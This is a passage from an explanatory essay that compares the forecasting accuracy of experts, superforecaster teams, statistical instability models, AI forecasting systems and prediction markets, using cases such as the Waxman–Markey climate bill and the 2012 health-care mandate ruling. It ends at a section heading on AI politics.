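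Ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment slowed after the first year. Twenty-two states ratified in 1972, eight in 1973, three in 1974, one in 1975, none in 1976 and one in 1977. No more ratified before the deadline, which Congress extended from 1979 to 1982, and several voted to withdraw. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, had started a campaign against the amendment in 1972. Opponents needed only 13 states to block it, and they could hold those while losing national polls. In *Why We Lost the ERA* (1986), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that many Americans supported equal rights in the abstract but disliked the idea of real changes in the roles of men and women. The states that agreed easily had gone first, so the early pace was a poor guide to how the rest would vote.

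The second case began on 25 May 2020, when a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. In early June, Gallup found that 19% of Americans named race relations as the country's top problem, the highest share since July 1968. Pew found that 67% of adults supported the Black Lives Matter movement. The House passed a police reform bill that month by 236 votes to 181, and many commentators thought a national law was finally within reach.

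Frank Newport, a senior scientist at Gallup, made a more sceptical forecast at the height of the protests. Based on the historical record, he expected mentions of race as the most important U.S. problem to eventually fall back to a relatively low level, all else being equal, and politicians would presumably then feel less pressure to act. By spring 2021 mentions were at 12%, according to *Most Important Problem Facing U.S* (2021). Support for Black Lives Matter had fallen to 55% by September 2020 and was about 51% in 2023. The political scientists Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman compared surveys from before and after the protests began and found that liberals and people with little racial prejudice came to see the police less favourably, while conservatives hardly changed or soon changed back.

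The House passed the bill again in March 2021, this time with the president's support, but Senate negotiations collapsed that September. Based on the lobbying study, the administration's backing gave the bill a fair chance. But it needed ten Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans' opinions had changed little. Many states did pass police reforms, including limits on neck restraints, so a forecast of no change would also have been wrong.

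### Republicans and same-sex marriage since 2022

Shifts that looked permanent can also partly reverse. Republican support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 37% in 2015 to 55% in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 49% in 2023, 46% in 2024 and 41% in 2025. Support among Democrats was 88% in 2025, so the national figure dropped only from 71% to 68%.

Atkinson and colleagues listed gay rights among the few issues on which American opinion moves in one direction for decades. That is still roughly true of the country as a whole, but no longer of Republicans. Nobody has established why Republican support has fallen. Disputes over transgender rights may have changed how Republicans see the whole subject, and part of the decline could come from a change in who identifies as Republican.

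The law has held so far. In December 2022 Congress required the federal government and every state to recognize same-sex marriages performed where they are legal, with votes from 39 House Republicans. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined a request to overturn *Obergefell*. But a forecast that extended the 2015 to 2022 trend in Republican support for three more years would have predicted about 63% support in 2025 and been wrong by 22 points.

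## How well do experts, forecasting teams and AI systems predict political and social change?

Most of the forecasts described so far are single cases, which people often remember because of how they turned out. Since the 1980s, psychologists have avoided that problem by collecting many predictions before anyone knows the outcomes and scoring all of them.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known collection of expert predictions after he noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as economic growth, the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war (*Forecasting tournaments*, 2014). On a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, for example that a government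 would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

Tetlock's results, published in 2005, showed that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same (summarized in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*). "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, did much worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and were readier to doubt themselves. Experts were also too confident. Nate Silver notes in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 15% of the events they said had no chance of happening did happen.

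Experts' accuracy fell as they looked further ahead and was close to chance at about five years. In 2023, Tetlock and several colleagues scored some longer forecasts from the same project, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the experts a fair chance, the researchers chose two things that rarely change, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage. Specialists may have done better only on nuclear weapons because a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces, while many of the border changes of that period came from the rapid break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

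### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, paid five university-based groups to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the group that won, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from the tournament, made by 743 people on 199 events over two years.

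In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested what made forecasters more accurate. Training in probability helped, partly because it taught people to start from the record of similar past events. Working in teams also helped, because people shared information and argued about their reasons. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project also put its best forecasters, the "superforecasters", in teams together.

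The project gained further accuracy from the way it combined forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, attribute its success partly to finding ways to push probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence and each says 70%, they know more together than any of them does alone, so the best combined forecast is higher than 70%. One formula for this is

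adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a is a number greater than 1. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment works in the other direction too, and turns 10% into 1%. It improves the average score, but it would also make the group's forecast of an unexpected upheaval even lower.

Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days. But most of the tournament questions closed within a year, and IARPA chose them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A question in March 1963 about whether a strong civil rights law would pass would probably have been excluded, because informed people would have put its chances at only a few per cent. The tournaments therefore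 provide strong evidence that some people forecast uncertain political events well, but very little evidence about how well they forecast events that almost nobody expects.

### Social scientists and the pandemic year

Tetlock's experts and the tournament forecasters mostly answered questions about particular events. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, asked social scientists to predict how American society would change month by month. Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, covers 12 series:

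- support for Democrats, support for Republicans and political polarization
- life satisfaction, and positive and negative emotion, all estimated from Twitter posts
- explicit (openly stated) and implicit (measured by reaction-time tests) bias against Black Americans and against Asian Americans
- explicit and implicit associations between gender and careers

The organizers gave each team the data from January 2017 to March 2020. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the 12 months from May 2020. Six months later the organizers supplied newer data and ran a second tournament, in which 120 teams, some old and some new, forecast the remaining six months. They measured error as

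error = average miss of the forecast / average month-to-month change in the past data

If support for a party usually moves by one point a month and a forecast misses by three points on average, the error is 3, which is the average miss divided by the usual monthly change. The study compared the scientists with 802 members of the public, who saw the same data, and with three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk (which adds typical past changes to the latest value) and a straight trend line.

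| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Series on which scientists beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on four of the twelve series (life satisfaction, polarization and the two gender measures). Average errors in the first tournament ranged from 1.04 on the easiest series to 5.92 on the hardest.

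Teams that used past data predicted more accurately than those that relied on theory or intuition, and simpler statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before. These advantages were small, and only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

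The forecast year included two shocks, the pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's murder in late May 2020. Many series moved unusually in the first six months and then began returning to their old levels. The teams had mostly started their forecasts near the last figures they had seen, so they underestimated the change. As a result, their average error was larger for the first six months (3.16) than for the last six (2.59), although forecasts usually become less accurate further into the future. Among the teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for those last six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 after they saw newer data.

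The series on bias against Black Americans are the closest thing to a test of a sudden shift in attitudes. In the first tournament, the teams overestimated this bias and made some of their largest errors on it. By November, these series had become easier to predict than others. The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that Floyd's murder caused the change but calls this explanation speculative. If the explanation is right, social scientists did not foresee the shift but forecast well once it appeared in the data. They might do better in calmer years, but those years would not test whether they can foresee sudden change.

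### Models of political instability

Statistical models have a better record than individual experts at identifying countries at risk of upheaval. The best-known model comes from a CIA-funded task force. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), the political scientist Jack Goldstone and colleagues used only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours were in armed conflict, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Two years ahead, the model distinguished more than 80% of the countries that went on to have civil wars, violent collapses of democracy and similar crises from those that stayed stable.

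The model is less useful in practice than that figure suggests. Suppose that 3 of the world's roughly 160 larger countries enter a crisis in a given year, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that do and 80% of those that don't. It will flag two or three of the three countries that enter a crisis and about 31 of the 157 that don't. A flagged country then has only about a 7% chance of a crisis that year. This is nearly four times the base rate, and useful to a government deciding where to send diplomats, but it does not show when an uprising will come.

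The risk factors can also change. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2020), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested Goldstone's model on later years and found it much less accurate, only partly because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. They found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings, so a model that works in one period may not work in the next.

### AI systems in late 2026

AI systems have improved faster at forecasting than at almost any time in the history of human forecasting research. The main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Its scores follow from the Brier score:

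score = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

According to Harford, in October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A year earlier, superforecasters had led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions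 taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which often concern one-off events, it ranked above the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this claim in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores come from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that the AI systems answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. According to *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, the superforecasters' score on questions from markets and forecasting websites rests on only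 57 resolved questions, compared with 521 for questions generated from data series.

The forecasting website Metaculus provides a fairer comparison because its ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The table gives the AI team's average score against the professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

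| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring. By the time Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead at Metaculus in its reply, that lead had nearly disappeared.

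Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now thinks they are close to the best humans. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support him. AI and the best human forecasters are now about equally accurate on ordinary questions that resolve within months. AI is also much faster and cheaper, so a campaign can ask it hundreds of questions that would have been too expensive to put to a team of superforecasters.

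### AI and rare political breaks

Researchers know much less about how well AI predicts sudden political change. They can't fairly test a model on 1989 or the Civil Rights Act, because its training data covers both. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve this, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). That paper therefore studies a war that began after its models were trained. Live tournaments avoid the problem, but most of their questions resolve within a few months, and few concern sudden political change.

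In the spring tournament, the AI team trailed the professionals by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions, the type closest to "will this law pass?", but beat them on questions with numerical answers. Metaculus warns that there were too few questions of each type to conclude much. AI systems tend to put too much weight on recent news and rumours, as *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found with an earlier generation of models. Giving those models news articles improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others.

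Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging helps much less when errors are correlated. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, the variance of their average error is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

times that of one forecaster. For three independent forecasters this is 0.33, so averaging removes two-thirds of the variance. For three with a correlation of 0.77 it is 0.85, so averaging removes only 15%. Three AI systems that agree a law will fail are therefore not much better evidence than one, and if one misses a break the others probably will too. Spiro's models are old by now, but newer ones still learn from much the same text.

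Conditional forecasts, which are especially useful when the trigger is unpredictable, have also been a weak point. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. He also reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander describes a pattern of forecasters underestimating AI progress every year.

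### Why forecasters bet on the status quo

Good forecasters usually start by assuming that things will stay as they are. Metaculus instructs its own AI systems that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This helps because most things stay the same from one year to the next. In the Washington lobbying study, policy had not changed on 68 of 98 issues after two years.

The habit also protects forecasters from overreacting to dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures traders quickly concluded that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and it did raise rates again. Good Judgment picked this example to advertise its forecasters, but it illustrates the logic well.

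The Brier score, which is based on squared error, shows how reliable a warning has to be before it is worth making. If breakthroughs normally happen in 3% of cases, a forecaster might raise her estimate from 3% to 30% whenever she sees a particular warning sign. When a breakthrough follows, her squared error is 0.49 instead of 0.94, an improvement of 0.45. When none follows, her squared error is 0.09 instead of 0.001, so she loses 0.09. Her score improves on average only if at least one in six of her warnings proves right. Few historical warning signs are known to be that reliable.

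Experts also have incentives to avoid clear warnings. At a June 2026 panel, Tetlock said that high-status forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, because "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). An expert who gives an upheaval a 30% chance will look foolish most of the time, while one who calls it "a distinct possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

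Forecasters who habitually predict the status quo go wrong almost only in the rare year when something changes sharply. A forecaster who gives a rare breakthrough a 3% chance every year, as Ada gave every law 2%, will have an excellent Brier score. But his forecast will be the same in the year of the breakthrough as in every other year, so it will give his readers no warning.

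## How well do prediction markets price new laws and court rulings?

Prediction markets give forecasters a financial reason to predict upheavals that others think unlikely. Someone who pays 3 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a law passes makes 97 cents if it does. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) dates organized betting on American elections to the 1880s. In 2026, traders exchange billions of dollars a month on Kalshi, which a US financial regulator oversees, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. But little of this money is on laws. About 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sport, according to an analysis in Asterisk (2026) by a former technology chief of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company.

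### From a price to a probability

For every trader who buys "yes" at 30 cents, another buys "no" at 70 cents, and the winner gets the dollar. A trader who believes the chance is q expects to gain q − 0.30 dollars on each "yes" contract, so traders who think 30% is too low buy and raise the price. Most traders can be badly informed without making the price inaccurate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) note in *Prediction Markets* that it is enough for rational traders to make the marginal trade, which sets the price.

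The price in a prediction market need not equal traders' average belief. Suppose all traders have the same amount of money, and each bets all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 60 cents, the two sides balance only if 60% of traders think the chance is above 60% and the other 40% think it is below. Their average belief could then be anything from 36% to 84%. The economist Charles Manski made this argument in 2006. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) discusses it alongside another 2006 result, in which Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth, if traders' attitude to risk takes a particular mathematical form.

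The wait for a payout is a bigger problem for contracts on laws. Suppose everyone is certain that a bill will fail, the contract expires in two years, and the exchange pays no interest. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere will pay no more than about 92 cents for "no", because 92 cents invested at that rate would also grow to about $1. The "yes" price can therefore stay near 8 cents even though nobody thinks the bill will pass. An exchange could reduce this distortion by paying interest on the money tied up in contracts. Fees also leave small errors uncorrected, because nobody gains by correcting a 1-cent error if a trade costs 2 cents.

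Prices are also less reliable when few people trade, because a single large order can move the price, and it may stay wrong for days. A contract pays according to its exact terms, so its price reflects the probability that those terms will be met, which may differ from the probability of the event a reader has in mind.

### The Waxman–Markey contract

The most closely studied market on a single bill is probably one that the online exchange Intrade ran in 2009 and 2010. It paid out if, by the end of 2010, the United States established a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Intrade would count the system as established once three reliable media sources reported that a federal law authorizing it had passed, even if permit trading had not begun.

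The contract didn't name a specific bill. Meng (2013), in *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records*, argues that traders were mostly betting on Waxman–Markey, the climate bill that passed the House on 26 June 2009, because Congress wasn't seriously considering any other bill of that kind. But some people on Intrade's message board thought that schemes for single industries were more likely.

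The bill's prospects peaked that summer and then declined, with one interruption in November, when Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the effort to write a Senate version. International climate talks in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding agreement in December, and in January 2010 the Democrats lost the Senate seat that had let them overcome a filibuster. Graham withdrew on 23 April, and the Senate abandoned the effort on 22 July. The price moved in the expected direction on the days of the main events, and it averaged 24% over the whole period.

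The market was tiny, with only 143 people trading a total of $190,000. On average, 30 contracts changed hands every two days. One large buyer accounted for 38% of the contracts and one large seller for 22%. Meng tested whether trading volume or these two traders distorted the results and found no sign that they did. The large buyer could not stop the price from falling when Graham left.

### What the bill would have cost

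Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley could not separate the law's effect on companies from the change in its chance of passing. Meng used the Intrade price to measure the second part. In simplified form,

company's share return = γ × change in contract price + normal return

where γ is the percentage by which the company's value would change if the law were certain to pass instead of certain to fail. If the contract rises by 10 points and the company's shares fall by 0.2% more than usual, γ is −2%.

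Meng estimated that the bill would have cut the value of listed American companies by about $150 billion, or roughly 1%. His estimates ranged from $120 billion to $190 billion, depending on how he defined the normal return. Using only the five clearest news days, he got $160 billion, but that estimate was very imprecise. He also checked whether investors were reacting to this particular bill. It promised free permits to manufacturing industries whose energy costs exceeded 5% of output and that faced enough foreign competition. When the bill's chances rose, shares in those industries did better than others.

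The method needs two main assumptions:

- Changes in the Intrade price are an unbiased measure of changes in what investors believe about this bill.
- Those changes don't coincide with changes in investors' beliefs about other climate policies.

The first assumption is a strong one for a market with 143 traders. Meng used only days on which the price was between 20 and 80 cents, since prices outside that range are more likely to be biased. The method also gives wrong estimates if the same news affects companies in some other way. The Democrats' loss of a Senate seat, for example, also made health care reform less likely. Meng left that day out of his five-day estimate, but the more precise figures use the whole period.

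### From 55% to 42%

Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. He and the economist Ashwin Rode estimated how this spending affected the bill's chances. They first used Intrade and share prices to work out how much each company stood to gain or lose. They then compared these stakes with the companies' lobbying budgets and found that companies with more at stake spent more.

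The last step was a game theory model in which companies spend money to raise or lower the probability of passage. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, explains that companies expecting to lose had more influence than companies expecting to gain, although the two groups spent similar amounts. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that, in the model, lobbying lowered the chance of passage from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued that 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage.

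The 55% is the model's estimate of what would have happened if nobody had lobbied, not a market price, and nobody can check it. Even the 42% is well above the contract's average price. An abstract by Rode, apparently of an earlier draft, gives different estimates, with a reduction of up to 12 points, worth $45 billion. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014) found that lobbying was equally effective for companies on both sides, which is the opposite of what the 2019 study concluded.

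The economist Kang used a different model to study energy policies in general and found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. Lobbying may have mattered far more for Waxman–Markey than for a typical energy proposal, but the large gap between the two estimates suggests that they depend heavily on the model. The study of lobbying on 98 issues is another reason for caution, because the side with more money won only about half the time.

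### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Courts are in some ways easier to forecast than Congress. The Supreme Court decides most of its cases by early summer, and in nearly every one the justices either uphold or reverse a lower court. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared the predictions of a statistical model with those of legal specialists for every case argued in the term that began in October 2002. The model used general features of a case, such as which lower court it came from, and ignored the particular law and facts. Three specialists predicted each case, according to Washington University's page on the project. The model and the specialists both made their predictions before oral argument.

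Martin, Quinn and Ruger report in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* that the model predicted 75% of case outcomes correctly, compared with 59.1% for the specialists. The specialists were slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes. The model did better on outcomes largely because it was better at predicting the votes of the five most conservative justices, including Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided a case. The specialists had more trouble with the justices in the centre.

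The Court reverses about two-thirds of the rulings it reviews in a typical term, so always guessing "reverse" would probably have beaten the specialists too and come fairly close to the model. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017), Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tested a later model on nearly two centuries of rulings. It correctly predicted about 70% of outcomes using only information available before each decision. Over the past century it beat the best simple rule by nearly five percentage points, a real but modest gain. Neither model was built to identify the few cases each decade that change how a field is governed.

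The June 2012 ruling on President Obama's health care law was one of those cases. Scientific American's *Care to Wager on the Supreme Court's ACA Ruling?* describes an Intrade contract that paid if the Court ruled by the end of the year that the individual mandate, the requirement to have health insurance, was unconstitutional. More than 21,000 people had bet on it, so thin trading was not the problem it had been for the climate contract.

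| Date in 2012 | Price of "mandate unconstitutional" |
|---|---|
| 25 March, the day before oral arguments | 35% |
| Within two days of the arguments | Above 60% |
| Earlier in June | Nearly 80% |
| Just before the ruling on 28 June | About 70–75% |

The March prices are from East Idaho News' *Betting Markets Predict Supreme Court Will Strike Down Individual Mandate*, and the June prices are from HuffPost's *Can we all agree now that there's not so much wisdom* (2012) and a column by David Leonhardt of the New York Times. The Court upheld the mandate by five votes to four. Traders would have had a better Brier score if they had ignored the oral arguments, since a 35% forecast that the Court would strike down the mandate has a squared error of 0.12, while a 75% forecast has an error of 0.56.

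The traders may have understood the arguments fairly well. At oral argument, several justices questioned whether Congress's power over commerce allowed the mandate, and five justices later ruled that it did not. But Chief Justice Roberts, one of the five, joined the four liberals in upholding the mandate as a tax. Other forecasters were no surer than Intrade's traders. In the spring, KFF Health News' *These Health Law Bets Aren't A Figure Of Speech* reported odds of 58% on Intrade, 54% among players of an online Supreme Court prediction game and 50% from a stock analyst.

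Events given a 75% chance should fail to happen a quarter of the time, so one miss doesn't show that Intrade's prices were badly calibrated. Koleman Strumpf, an economist who studies these markets, told East Idaho News before the ruling that decisions by "small groups of people in a closed room" are hard to forecast. A Senate deal that depends on one member is also hard to forecast.

### What the accuracy studies measure

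Recent studies of market accuracy disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. They report that 93% of markets on PredictIt, which limits how much each person can bet, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

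This measure is crude because it is based roughly on whether the price favoured what happened, so a price of 51 cents can count as much as one of 99. It also depends on the questions each exchange offers. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that markets on odd details, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, though PredictIt still did better. They also found a sign of inefficiency that is harder to dismiss. The prices of a Trump win and a Harris win should add up to $1, but they did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election.

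Crane and Strumpf, who used data supplied by Kalshi, reached a more favourable conclusion using Brier scores, where lower is better. In the national race, Kalshi and three other markets without low betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and PredictIt scored 0.219. Forecasting models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as forecasting 50% every day. In 24 House races, where traders had bet less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241.

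The national comparison rests on a single outcome. A score of 0.166 corresponds to a price of about 59 cents for Trump. If Harris had won, the same price would have scored about 0.35, and the poll-based models would have looked much better. Scoring the price every day does not solve this, because each day's forecast is scored against the same result.

The evidence on interest rates is stronger because the Federal Reserve decides on them eight times a year. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, reports that at every meeting since 2022, the Fed made the decision that Kalshi traders had thought most likely the day before. Traditional interest rate futures were slightly less accurate because of one meeting in September 2024. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were similar to those in a survey of professional forecasters. Its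 forecasts of headline inflation were a little better than the consensus of economists, and its unemployment forecasts were about as good.

These results don't carry over to new laws. Federal Reserve officials meet on known dates, choose among a few possible rates, and usually signal their thinking in advance.

### Political prices and the middle of the scale

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared calibration across topics, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The table shows some of the results for Kalshi.

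| Subject | Average gap between price and outcome rate | Brier score | Contracts that paid "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 points | 0.119 | 40% |
| Finance | 1.6 points | 0.156 | 38% |
| Sport | 0.8 points | 0.185 | 41% |

Politics had by far the worst calibration and still the best Brier score. Traders were good at telling political events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but prices sat too close to 50 cents. Le corrects them with a formula equivalent to the one that sharpens a group's average forecast. Its exponent is 1 when prices are well calibrated and above 1 when they are too close to 50 cents. For political contracts about a week before they closed, it was 1.83. At that exponent, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and a price of 10 cents to about 2%, ignoring a smaller correction for whether "yes" contracts pay out too often in general.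 The same bias appeared on Polymarket, so it probably does not come from the rules of one exchange.

There are far fewer political events than trades. Le's most cautious test of the Kalshi political data sorts the contracts into 850 related groups, many of which must have closed on the same election night. If the favourites won nearly all of those, the prices would look too close to 50% even if they had been reasonable.

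### What is known about bills

Le's political category mixes elections with government policy and does not separate bills. Contracts on the Trump administration, which may be the closest to policy markets in the data, had exponents from 0.54 to 1.64, so their prices were sometimes too far from 50% and sometimes too close to it. Nobody seems to have published a study that scores markets on legislation separately.

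The general political results may not apply to bills, because most bills fail. In Le's Kalshi data, 40% of political contracts paid "yes", while in the lobbying study significant change occurred on only 17 of 98 issues within two years. Many prices on bills will therefore be low, and interest costs and the tendency to overpay for long shots matter most at low prices. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents, which leaves out many contracts on bills that traders consider hopeless.

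Testing these prices properly would take many bills. Suppose ten unrelated bills each trade at 10 cents, which implies a 10% chance of passing. If that price is right, there is a 35% chance that none passes. If the true chance for each bill is only 2%, that rises to 82%. Seeing all ten fail would tell us little about whether 10 cents was the right price. The same problem applies to the 5% price on the CLARITY Act and to contracts on AI bills.

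Asterisk comes closest to measuring policy markets as a group. It counted 1,710 on Kalshi and Polymarket since the start of 2024, with $1.42 billion in trading. Almost half of that trading was on three subjects: a government shutdown, Judy Shelton's possible nomination as Federal Reserve chair, and a TikTok ban. Asterisk judged the busy policy markets accurate. It found the 196 tariff markets the most useful, but tariffs depended mostly on the president, not on votes in Congress.

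Asterisk also found that markets with heavier trading were more accurate, but only if they lasted at least 90 days. This is consistent with Clinton and Huang, who found no such link in the last five weeks of a campaign. It suggests that forecasts of legislation may be less accurate, because bills usually take months or years and few contracts on them attract much money.

### Do prices move before the news?

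In most of these cases, prices moved with the news. The Waxman–Markey contract moved about three times as much as usual around five major political events. On Kalshi, the probability of an interest rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after two Federal Reserve governors made encouraging remarks, then fell after a strong jobs report. These reactions were sensible and help readers judge how much a piece of news matters, but the earlier prices did not predict the news.

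Markets have also missed events that nobody was yet discussing. In December 2021, a Kalshi contract on whether German Covid cases would exceed a high threshold traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and later resolved "yes". Asterisk concludes that markets monitor known risks but do not detect new ones, partly because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders.

One exception came in June 2025, when, according to Asterisk, traders put the chance of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that week at 58% while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. The strikes took place. The traders may have taken President Trump's public threats more seriously than the experts did, and some may also have had inside information.

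Insider trading could make a market much better at anticipating decisions by a few people. When Joe Manchin and Chuck Schumer were secretly reviving the climate law in July 2022, only they, their staff and a few others could have corrected a price that was too low. But people with inside information do not always trade on it, or trade enough to move the price. In 2012 the justices and their clerks knew before the public that the mandate would survive. Afflictor's *The Market — The Wisdom Of Crowds — Turned Out To Be Wrong* quotes a column by Leonhardt, who checked Intrade several times a day as rumours spread and found that the odds had "barely budged".

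When insiders trade, other people lose money to them and may stop trading. The market would then have fewer traders in the months before any insider knows anything. Insider trades may also move the price only hours or days before the announcement, too late for someone who has to draft a bill or hire staff.

Outsiders also have trouble telling why a price has jumped. In autumn 2024, large bets raised Trump's price on Polymarket above his price elsewhere. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was manipulating the market, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Trading records don't settle the question either. According to LeCompte's summary of an April 2026 study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, skilled traders and professional market makers, together about 3% of accounts, took over 30% of the profits. Some 44% of the skilled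 traders remained skilled in later data, so they were not merely lucky, but winning trades don't show whether a trader studied the subject or was tipped off by an insider.

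## Have forecasters anticipated the politics of AI so far?

Few people wrote down a probability for the Clean Air Act or the Civil Rights Act before Congress passed them. Forecasters have made numerical forecasts about AI regulation for several years, so some can be compared with what governments and voters did. They have been right that Congress would not pass a broad AI law, but they were much less prepared for the US government to limit access to new AI models without a new law, as it did twice in June 2026.

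### Three surprises before 2026

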